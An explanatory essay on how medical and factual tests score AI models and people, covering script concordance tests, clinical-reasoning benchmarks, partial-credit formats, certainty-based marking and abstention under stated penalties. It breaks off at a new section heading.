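A small panel gives a poor picture of expert opinion on any single question. If 60% of all doctors would choose an answer, the share in a random panel of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The share of experts who hold a view also differs from the probability that the view is true. If six doctors in ten think a patient has had a stroke, the patient's chance of having had one could be 5% or 95%. Matching the spread of opinion is a sensible goal for a model meant to report what experts think, but a model meant to diagnose the patient should aim for the correct diagnosis and may have good reason to agree with the minority.

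Many tests still use the majority answer as the correct one. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 160 chatbot replies with the majority view of experts who agreed only moderately. Right-or-wrong marking would have treated the 68 replies that differed from the majority alike, although 49 raised a safety concern and 19 did not.

### How a script concordance test works

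Medical schools have long had an exam format, the script concordance test, that gives credit for minority opinions. It is named after "illness scripts", the linked knowledge that experienced doctors are supposed to recall when they see a familiar pattern. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that shows the steps.

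1. The candidate reads a short case, or vignette. A 63-year-old woman is in the emergency department with weakness on her left side.
2. The test proposes a hypothesis, such as a stroke.
3. New information arrives. The patient uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day.
4. The candidate chooses a number from −2 to +2 for the effect on the hypothesis. A reply of −1 or +1 means that the hypothesis has become less or more probable, and 0 means that nothing has changed. The two ends of the scale mean that it is now practically excluded (−2) or practically certain (+2).
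5. A panel of experts answers the same question independently. The credit for a reply is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular reply.

Suppose six experts on a panel of ten choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses +2. A candidate who answers 0 gets 6/6, or 1. An answer of +1 gets 3/6, or 0.5, and +2 gets 1/6, or about 0.17. Nobody chose −1 or −2, so those answers get no credit.

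The ten experts would average only 0.77 on this question, so a score of 70% on such a test does not mean that 30% of the answers were wrong. The formula also does not account for how far apart two replies are. If five experts choose −1, four choose +1 and one chooses 0, a candidate who says the information supports the hypothesis gets 0.8, while one who says it makes no difference gets 0.2. This is reasonable if both camps have good arguments, but perverse if the four experts who chose +1 misread the question.

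Although the credit is graded, a candidate's best strategy is to give the single reply they expect most experts to choose. A candidate who is 51% sure of that reply will answer the same way as one who is 99% sure. The format records the range of opinion in the panel but does not measure the candidate's confidence.

### Language models on 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident (a doctor in specialist training) at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for language models, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the benchmark has 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished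 specialist training).

The published study covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the scores of five.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They did much worse than they usually do on medical multiple-choice tests. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage. One of them, o3, came first, but GPT-4o, which has no such training, beat the other three in the table.

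Models chose the ends of the scale too often. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the study's finding that models tuned for reasoning "underused the 0 response". In The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the questions contained information that should not have changed the diagnosis. Doctors generally ignored it, while the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. On those figures, a typical model lost full credit on roughly 27% of the test by reacting to irrelevant details.

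Ordinary exam questions give little practice in judging which details matter. Exam writers usually include each detail for a reason, so a candidate who assumes that every detail matters will often be right. McCoy points out that multiple-choice exams supply all the information needed for the answer, which a doctor on a ward rarely has.

### Does the test measure judgement or use of the scale?

In 2013, the medical educators Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage argued that examiners might be misinterpreting script concordance scores. They reanalysed an existing test and found that a candidate who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most real candidates. Lubarsky and colleagues replied that the panel for that test had only eight members, and that an important exam needs at least 15 for reliable scores. They repeated the calculation on three tests with larger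 panels.

| Test | Real candidates, average | Answering 0 throughout | Random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

The trick no longer beats most candidates, but it still scores well. In radiation oncology it would have slightly outscored the medical students, who averaged 51.6. It would also have roughly matched the lowest score in the table of language models, 52.1%. The comparison is loose because the sets of questions differ, but it suggests that a score in the low fifties establishes little.

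Candidates can also score higher by avoiding the ends of the scale, for a similar reason. Suppose a candidate can tell that new information supports a hypothesis but not how strongly. On one question, six experts choose +2 and four choose +1. On another, six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. Answering +1 to both earns 0.67 + 1, or 1.67, while answering +2 to both earns 1 + 0.17, or 1.17. In the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, +2 or −2 was the experts' most popular answer on only 15% to 29% of the questions.

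Part of the gap between doctors and language models could therefore come from how they use the scale. A model that rates a finding as decisive when the panel rates it as merely helpful gets the direction of the evidence right but still loses most of the credit. The wording of the scale adds to the problem, because −1 and +1 describe a change in probability while −2 and +2 describe the resulting probability. If a hypothesis was already almost ruled out and the new information is irrelevant, both 0 and −2 are defensible.

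How people use the scale cannot explain the red herrings, though, because saying that an irrelevant detail makes a stroke more likely is wrong whether the reply is +1 or +2. A tester could separate the two effects by merging the replies into "less likely", "no change" and "more likely" and scoring again. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale, partly because the five-point version leads panels into misunderstandings. But a three-point scale rewards guessing more. In the radiation oncology test, random replies would have scored 43.7 on three points instead of 35.8 on five.

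Examiners can also change the mix of questions. See, Tan and Lim found that candidates gained nothing by avoiding the extremes once the panel's favourite reply was an extreme one on half the questions. Lubarsky and colleagues found that answering 0 throughout stopped being worthwhile on one test if 0 was the favourite on fewer than about 7% of the questions. They were uneasy about cutting those questions, because recognising irrelevant information is part of a doctor's job. Cutting them would be a bad remedy in tests of language models, because McCoy's team found the models weakest on those questions.

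A deeper objection is that the whole panel may be wrong. A script concordance test gives full credit for a mistake that most experts share, and marks down a candidate who avoids it. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. Defenders of the test answer that scores rise with training and predict how candidates later do in oral exams. This is good evidence that the test measures something doctors learn, but weaker evidence that what they learn is correct, because doctors also learn their profession's habits, whether or not those habits are right.

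A test can ask for reasons as well as answers. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 students explain their answers in writing, so that credit earned through faulty reasoning would count as a false positive. A test can also replace the panel's opinion with measured frequencies where they exist. For a common medical test such as a chest X-ray, published studies may show how often patients with a given result have the disease, and a model's probability can be scored against that frequency.

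### Newer models and real hospital notes

Most of the models McCoy tested are now several generations old. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to real notes from an emergency department, and a 2026 version of the study includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It contains 194 cases with 787 steps. At each step the model receives new information, such as a laboratory result, uses the scale from −2 to +2 to update its assessment of several competing diagnoses, and ranks them.

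This test has a single answer key, made by two emergency physicians who annotated every step and a third who settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, and the key does not show how often they differed. The scoring partly makes up for this by counting answers further from the key as larger disagreements. An answer one point away counts as a quarter of a full disagreement, and +2 in place of −2 counts as a full one. The total is adjusted so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

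Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and a small model, Phi-4, scored 0.54. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without extended reasoning, and Claude was significantly worse at ranking the diagnoses with it. On the final ranking, the best model's correlation with the physicians' consensus was 0.63, while the two physicians' correlation with each other was 0.77. This comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, since agreeing with a consensus is usually easier than agreeing with an individual.

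Not all reasoning models still have the habit of reacting to every new finding. Claude changed its view of a diagnosis 737 times with extended reasoning and 418 times without it, while GPT-5.2 did so 323 times with it and 354 times without. Models did much better when Mehandru and colleagues gave them a physician's explanation of each new finding, which suggests that they had the medical knowledge and struggled to weigh the evidence. But some explanations nearly gave away the answer, for example by naming the least likely diagnosis.

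The study also includes a measure that needs no answer key. It checks whether a model that calls a diagnosis more likely also moves it up the ranking. GPT-5.2 always did, while Claude with extended reasoning did so 87% of the time. Reiter gives a similar case from medical summaries. If one line reports no family history of bowel problems and another reports that the father had colon cancer, a grader can tell there is an error without knowing which line is true.

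### Two clinical studies with opposite headlines

In April 2026, a study of medical reasoning reported that language models usually failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Another study that month reported that a model had outperformed physicians, largely at producing such lists. Much of the contrast comes from differences in how the answers were scored.

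In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual, from the first symptoms to treatment. At each stage, the model had to select every correct option and no incorrect one. Models often failed on more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. They failed least often on the final diagnosis, less than 40% of the time according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

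In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues mainly tested o1-preview, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They graded lists of diagnoses from 0 to 5 using the Bond score. A list gets 5 if the patient's actual disease is anywhere on it, according to their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

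Suppose a patient turns out to have disease B, and the manual lists A, B, C and D as the diseases to consider.

| Model's list | All-or-nothing marking (JAMA Network Open) | Bond score (Science) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Pass | 5 |
| B, C, D | Fail | 5 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | Fail | 5 |
| A, C, D | Fail | Below 5 |

The all-or-nothing rule penalizes long lists heavily. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would fail 39% of questions with three options and 80% of questions with ten. Other figures from Rao and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and accuracy on the differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis, which implies that the accuracy figures give credit for partly correct selections. That would also explain how Mass General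 Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* could report that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. Differential diagnosis was the weakest stage on both measures, so the weakness is probably real. But the failure rate can't show that settling too early is the cause, because it counts a model that named only one disease the same as a model that named two too many. The study also has no figure for doctors, and the researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

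They also propose a new score, which they argue reveals differences that accuracy hides. They plot a model's accuracy at five stages on five evenly spaced spokes and measure the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. If a model has the same accuracy at every stage, its score is that accuracy squared. Squaring accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, close to the reported score range of 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra spread between models therefore comes from the squaring, and the new score ranks them in almost the same order as accuracy does.

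The Bond score is generous in the opposite direction. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview's first suggestion was correct 52% of the time, and its list included the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. Also counting lists that were only very close or helpful raised the figure to 98%. The score doesn't penalize longer lists, so a cautious doctor who writes down three diseases is at a disadvantage against a model that writes down ten.

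The most widely quoted result, a median of 89% for the model and 34% for physicians with their usual resources, comes from five cases about how to manage a patient. The critic allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme mostly adds points for each sensible step and rarely penalises needless ones. One question offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss, and ordering every test loses no points. The physicians' results also came from an earlier study. But longer answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and scored only 42% on the same cases. Marking the replies again, with points deducted for unnecessary tests, would show how much answer length contributed.

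The better evidence comes from an experiment that used the records of 76 real emergency patients. Two physicians and o1, a later version of the model, listed possible diagnoses from the same records. Other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The figures show the share of lists that included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
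|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led the better physician by nine patients at arrival and by two at admission. The markers gave the same score only 54% of the time, so a lead of two patients means little. The nine-patient lead is more impressive, though generous scoring of lists of diagnoses helps most when there is little information to narrow the list. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions about patients in real time.

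The two studies also used different kinds of answer key. Doctors eventually establish what disease a patient has, so the Bond score compares a list with something close to a fact. Which diseases belong on the list before then is a matter of judgement, and Rao and colleagues took that judgement from one manual and applied their strictest rule to it. They could instead have asked 15 or more doctors to write a list for each case, given credit for each disease according to how many doctors had included it, and deducted points for diseases that none of them had. Brodeur and colleagues took a step towards giving diseases different weights by counting the "cannot-miss" ones, which are too dangerous to overlook. The model o1-preview typically included 92% of these, and its advantage over physicians was not statistically significant.

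## How can a test give credit for partial knowledge?

A candidate is asked whether the Suez Canal opened in 1769, 1819, 1869 or 1919. She knows it opened in the nineteenth century but can't choose between 1819 and the correct answer, 1869. Nobody disputes the answer, so scoring her against a panel's opinions would not earn her partial credit. Depending on her guess, a binary test will give her either full credit, as if she knew the date, or none, as if she knew nothing.

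The traditional remedy, correction for guessing, deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for a wrong choice among k options, or 1/3 of a mark when there are four. A blind guesser then averages 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0, the same as for a blank. A candidate who has narrowed the date down to two options has a one-in-two chance, so she averages 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 and should guess. Under this penalty, answering is better than leaving a blank whenever the chance of being right is above 1/k, here 25%. But she will get either 1 or −1/3 on this question, and neither mark shows that she had ruled out two of the options.

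### Striking out options

In elimination testing, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed in the 1950s, candidates strike out the options they believe are wrong. Under the traditional marking scheme, they earn 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong option they strike out and lose 1 point if they strike out the right answer. Our candidate strikes out 1769 and 1919 and earns 2/3 of a point.

If she strikes out a third date, she will gain another 1/3 of a point if the date is wrong and lose 1 point if it is right. Striking out a date that has probability q of being right raises her expected score only when (1 − q)/3 is greater than q, or when q is below 1/4, so each strike is a yes-or-no decision with a threshold of 25%. She gives both remaining dates a probability of 1/2, so she should stop.

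Some tests ask candidates to choose every option that could be right. If a candidate has narrowed four dates to 1819 and 1869, choosing those two gives the examiner the same information as striking out the other two, so the two formats can differ only in how they are marked. If a selection containing the right answer earns 1 divided by the number of options chosen, she gets 1/2 when either date is right. She would average the same by guessing between them on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

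Traditional elimination marking gives 2/3 of a mark to a candidate who strikes out two wrong options of four. Guessing between the other two under the ordinary penalty would average 1/3, so a class's marks rise under elimination marking although nobody has learned more. In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) used a stricter scheme by Arnold and Arnold. On a question with k options, striking out x wrong ones earns x/((k − x)(k − 1)), and striking out the right one loses 1/(k − 1), however many others the candidate strikes out. The same candidate now earns 2/(2 × 3), or 1/3, which is what she would average by guessing.

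That equality holds only if she is evenly divided. If she thinks 1869 is 60% likely, choosing it earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47, while admitting doubt still earns 0.33. The stricter scheme avoids inflating marks, but it rewards candidates for hiding their doubt whenever they favor one answer.

### Spreading probability over the options

In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed letting candidates divide their confidence among the options, and a year later Shuford and colleagues developed rules for scoring such answers. Our candidate would put 50% on 1819 and 50% on 1869, and her squared errors would add up to 0.5. The total would be 0.75 for someone who put 25% on every option and 0 for someone certain of the right answer. Multiplying each total by 4/3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives exam marks of 1/3, 0 and 1.

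This is a proper scoring rule, so bluffing lowers her expected score. If she picks one of the two dates at random and puts 100% on it, she gets either 1 or about −1.67, an average of −1/3. The table compares the formats for a candidate who is evenly divided between two dates.

| Format | Reply that admits her doubt | Mark for that reply | Average mark for picking one of the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
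| Right or wrong | Blank | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 1/3 | Blank | 0 | 0.33 |
| Elimination, traditional marks | Strike out 1769 and 1919 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Elimination, stricter marks | Strike out 1769 and 1919 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probabilities, squared error | 50% on each of two dates | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Only the last format would let her report that she thought 1869 was 60% likely. But she would have to give four numbers for every question, which is a lot of work in an exam with 250 questions.

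### Certainty-based marking

The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin simplified the reply at University College London (UCL). In certainty-based marking, the candidate chooses one answer and a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that number of marks, and an error costs 0, 2 or 6. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average marks are:

- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
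- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when p = 4p − 2, which is at p = 2/3, or about 67%. Levels 2 and 3 give the same expected mark when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which is at p = 4/5, or 80%. A candidate does best by choosing level 1 when their chance of being right is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for a widely used online teaching platform, explains that the levels aren't described with words like "very sure" because people use them differently.

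For the Suez question, our candidate should choose level 1, where she would average 0.5 marks out of a possible 3. Level 2 would average 0 and level 3 would average −1.5. Someone who could not rule out any date would also choose level 1, so our candidate's reply does not show that she knew the century. Certainty-based marking measures confidence in the chosen answer, not what the candidate knows about the others. It also never rewards abstention, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks.

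### Do these formats measure knowledge better?

The best evidence for certainty-based marking comes from Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006). He analysed 17 medical exams at UCL, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students, who had practised the format beforehand. He measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when students who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. It was 92.4% for the certainty-based scores and 88.7% for the number of right answers. By the standard formula relating reliability to length, an exam scored by the number of right answers would have to be about 55% longer to be as reliable as one with certainty-based marking.

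A score could be more reliable only because it reflects a stable habit of the test-taker, such as boldness. To check this, Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd and even questions and compared how well the scores on one half predicted those on the other.

| Scores compared across the two halves | Correlation, all students | Correlation, bottom third of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with right answers | 0.814 | 0.428 |
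| Certainty-based scores with right answers | 0.829 | 0.460 |
| Certainty-based scores with each other | 0.859 | 0.560 |

Certainty-based scores on one half of the questions predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers on the first half did, so they contain some extra information about knowledge. But most of the improvement appears only when certainty-based scores on one half are used to predict certainty-based scores on the other, and some of that could come from students' habits of confidence. Gardner-Medwin had also raised the marks of students who misjudged their certainty, by 1.2% on average, so his figures describe a more lenient scheme than the one above. The adjustment exceeded 2% for underconfidence on 18% of papers and for overconfidence on 3.1%.

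Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tried the format with 89 students in Ljubljana on a voluntary revision test of 20 questions. The average score was nearly the same with certainty included (80.4%) as for accuracy alone (79.8%), but many students' ranks changed. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 78% found the format fair and 94% found it useful. Some objected that a student who knew less could get a better grade, and several expected more stress if it counted towards their degree.

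Vanderoost and colleagues tested elimination in real exams taken by 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium. First-year master's students took paediatrics with the stricter elimination marks and gynaecology with the ordinary penalty, and second-year students did the reverse. After adjustment for ability, gender and exam date, average scores did not differ significantly between the two methods. Students used elimination to express doubt on 15% to 19% of questions and left fewer blanks than under the ordinary penalty.

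Fewer students chose a single answer under elimination, which Vanderoost and colleagues take as indirect evidence of less guessing. Only about a quarter of the class answered the questionnaire. Those students reported less stress under elimination, averaging 3.10 on a five-point scale compared with 3.63 under the penalty, but strongly agreed that elimination took longer. According to the abstract, students preferred elimination, but the preference was not statistically significant.

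### Who leaves questions blank?

A penalty for wrong answers can make a score depend on attitudes to risk as well as knowledge. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave people 20 history questions from SAT subject test practice papers. Each question had five options, so a blind guess scored zero on average when wrong answers lost 1/4 of a point. Participants earned 50 cents a point if the computer picked that part of the experiment for payment.

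Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but with a penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women skipped 2.84. Baldiga then made everyone answer all 20 questions and state their confidence, and found no difference between men and women in knowledge or confidence. People who skipped questions scored lower than others who knew as much. For example, someone who skips a question they had a 50% chance of getting right gives up 0.375 points on average.

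Participants also chose among gambles with odds like those of the test questions, and these choices measured their attitudes to risk. Risk attitudes explain less than half of the gender difference in skipping questions, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*.

The effect on real exam results is less clear. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university took an exam in which researchers randomly varied which questions carried penalties. Women outscored men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with penalties. Risk aversion changed which questions students answered but not their overall scores. In the Leuven gynaecology exam, women taking the first session under the penalty left 8.4 of 80 questions blank on average, and men left 6.6. Under elimination, women left 2.6 blank and men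 left 2.8. That comparison involves different year groups, but it suggests that candidates will show doubt if they can do so without giving up all the marks.

A reward for blanks raises the same problem as a penalty for errors. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests. Wrong answers always scored 0, while blanks scored 0 on half the questions and 1 on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys on both halves, and the difference was larger where blanks earned a mark.

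The SAT dropped its quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers in 2016. College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) says the change would make the test more straightforward, help students use their time well, and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the skills being measured. According to Inside Higher Ed, students had been working out how many options to eliminate before guessing was worthwhile. Eliminating one of the five was enough, since a guess among the other four gained an average of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or 1/16 of a mark. A student who didn't know this could lose marks for reasons unrelated to reading or algebra.

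### Do the objections apply to AI systems?

Stress isn't a practical obstacle to using these formats with AI systems, and any extra time they take just means more computing. But models differ in how readily they guess, which distorted the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA much as risk attitudes can distort exam results. An AI tester can do what Baldiga did and run every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, though this would be impractical in a university entrance exam.

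The College Board's main objection is much weaker for AI. A student can be good at algebra without knowing when to guess on a multiple-choice test, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug depends on it to recognise when it does not know the answer. A test of such a system should therefore measure how it decides whether to answer, provided this is reported separately from how much the system knows.

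Students and teachers told Vanderoost and colleagues that they disliked giving partial credit to a candidate who had failed to rule out a dangerously wrong option. A doctor torn between two harmless drugs would get the same mark as one torn between a harmless drug and a lethal one. This objection matters at least as much for AI. Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017), in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, addressed it in an exam for 330 medical students by recording both how certain the students were and whether they avoided unsafe options. An AI test could address it by penalizing dangerous options more heavily.

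### The distributional correctness score

A language model that picks an answer usually also gives some probability to the others, so a tester can look for partial knowledge without asking for a special kind of reply. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and calculates:

DCS = (p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_idk)

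Here p_c is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, P_W is the total for all the wrong answers, and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that abstains completely scores 0. Burns also lets the tester weight right and wrong answers differently, which moves the threshold for answering just as an ordinary penalty does. If the three probabilities add up to 1, the unweighted formula simplifies to p_c² − P_W².

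Burns compares two invented models that each give the right answer a 40% probability, higher than for any other answer. They would have the same accuracy. The last column below shows the average score each would get if a tester drew many answers from it and deducted 1 point for each wrong one.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | DCS | Average with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
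| 1 | 40% | 59% | 1% | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 40% | 21% | 39% | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The second model is clearly safer to consult. The DCS reflects that, and so does the ordinary penalty if the tester scores many answers instead of only the most likely one.

The DCS gives little credit for partial knowledge on the Suez question. A model that assigns 50% to each of two dates scores 0.25 − 0.25, or 0, the same as if it had abstained. It gets some credit for knowing the century, since a model that assigns 25% to every date would score −0.5.

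A larger problem arises if developers train models to maximise the score. Suppose a model has good reason to be 60% confident of 1869 and 40% confident of 1819. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected DCS of 0.04, while putting 100% on 1869 gives 0.2. In general, the best strategy is to put 100% on the most likely answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise to put 100% on "I don't know". Training on this score would therefore push a model to remove the differences in confidence that the score is meant to measure.

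Burns says the DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. He argues that a factual question has one settled answer, so there is no frequency for the model's probabilities to match. That is true of a single question, but a model can still be well or badly calibrated over many questions, and a user would want to know which.

### Results on six small models

Burns applied the score to 12 existing benchmarks and six models, all small even by 2025 standards, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each prompt, Burns told the model that it might lose points for mistakes and that "I don't know" would score 0. The table shows averages over the 12 benchmarks, with the DCS multiplied by 100.

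| Model | Accuracy | DCS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | 44.4% | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 37.8% | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.0% | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.2% | −15.8 |
| Llama TFree HAT 7B | 27.9% | −11.6 |
| DialoGPT-Medium | 17.5% | −21.6 |

The most accurate of the six models came fifth on the DCS. The highest score on any benchmark was 19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. On half of the benchmarks, all the models scored below zero, which Burns interprets as a sign of a significant tendency to hallucinate.

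The negative scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the DCS depends heavily on the number of options. A model that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over the options and "I don't know" would score 0 on a question with two options, −32 with four and about −66 with ten. Every model scored below zero on six benchmarks, none of which is among the four with two options. MMLU Pro, which has up to ten options, had the lowest average, but its scores ranged from −62, close to that of a model that knew nothing, to −35, which is far better.

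The probability of "I don't know" is also a doubtful measure of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of exactly 0% on three benchmarks. Burns attributes such results to a failure to follow the format. But the model also scored exactly 0 when he deducted a point for each wrong choice, so it cannot have chosen any wrong answers. "I don't know" must have been its most likely reply to every question, including one on whether salt or cilantro raises the boiling point of water. Burns had made the phrase similar in length to the other options, but its probability evidently still depended on how well it fitted the prompt.

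### When the probabilities are hidden

Calculating the DCS requires the model's probabilities for all the options. A tester can get these from a model with published weights or from a provider whose interface reports them, but many commercial systems return only text.

A tester can instead use repeated sampling. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method of asking a model the same question several times and using the share of right answers as a graded measure of its knowledge. This needs no list of options, so it also works on open-ended questions. To find out what the model has ruled out, a tester would have to look at the wrong answers too. If half the replies to the Suez question are 1869, the model knows less when the rest are scattered over three centuries than when they are all 1819.

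Asking the model to state a percentage for each option uses fewer resources but may give a different result. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares stated percentages with the probabilities of the answer letters on questions about the opinions of groups of people. The letter probabilities matched how the models behaved but were too concentrated on a few options. The stated percentages captured the spread of opinion better but did not always match the models' behaviour. If the same happens with factual questions, a model could state 50% for each of two dates and still choose 1869 every time, so a tester should report which distribution they scored.

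A marker can also look for partial knowledge in a single written answer. AA-Omniscience used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not answered. Jackson and colleagues chose that model because it agreed with human markers more closely than the others they tried. The approach suits questions that don't list possible answers, but someone has to decide in advance whether an answer such as "the nineteenth century" counts as partly correct.

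## Do AI systems follow a stated penalty for wrong answers?

A penalty for wrong answers can change how a model answers only if the model is told about it. Testers have usually applied the penalty when adding up the score, so the question has not indicated how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states in the question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. Students usually have this information in an exam and use it to decide whether to guess.

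In the experiment, the rule came straight after the question. For a threshold of 0.75, it began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gave an abstention 75% of the marks for a right answer. For a threshold of zero, the rule was to never abstain and to make a best guess. A test with several thresholds can therefore measure both how accurate a model is when it has to guess and how well it adjusts its rate of abstention as the penalty for errors rises.

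### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment in February 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models from late 2025. The thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per wrong answer. They wanted to know whether stating the penalty would give developers a reason to adopt the safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

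| Model | No rule stated, plain accuracy | Told never to abstain, plain accuracy | Threshold of 0.5 stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score when the prompt stated no rule and raised every score when the prompt stated one. The middle column slightly overstates the safeguard's benefit, because abstaining was pointless there and the model instead chose the better of its two replies. In the last column the safeguard did abstain, but at a penalty of 1 it would have helped even if the model had not known about the penalty. For example, when the prompt stated no rule, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's penalised score from 0.43 to 0.52.

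The models' scores without the safeguard are better evidence that they used the rule. Stating the threshold of 0.5 raised the penalised scores of all four models. Grok 4's rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to the opposite instruction. When it had to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% without any gain in knowledge.

The models did much worse at the two higher thresholds. In all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. A program that always abstained would have scored zero. Without the safeguard, the models' scores ranged from −0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5 at a threshold of 0.75, and from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro at 0.9 (Moon, 2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*).

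A score below zero means that a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was below the threshold. The model may have overestimated its chance of being right, or it may have had a reasonable estimate and failed to compare it with the threshold. The scores alone do not show which of these happened.

### Does more abstention mean that a model is following the rule?

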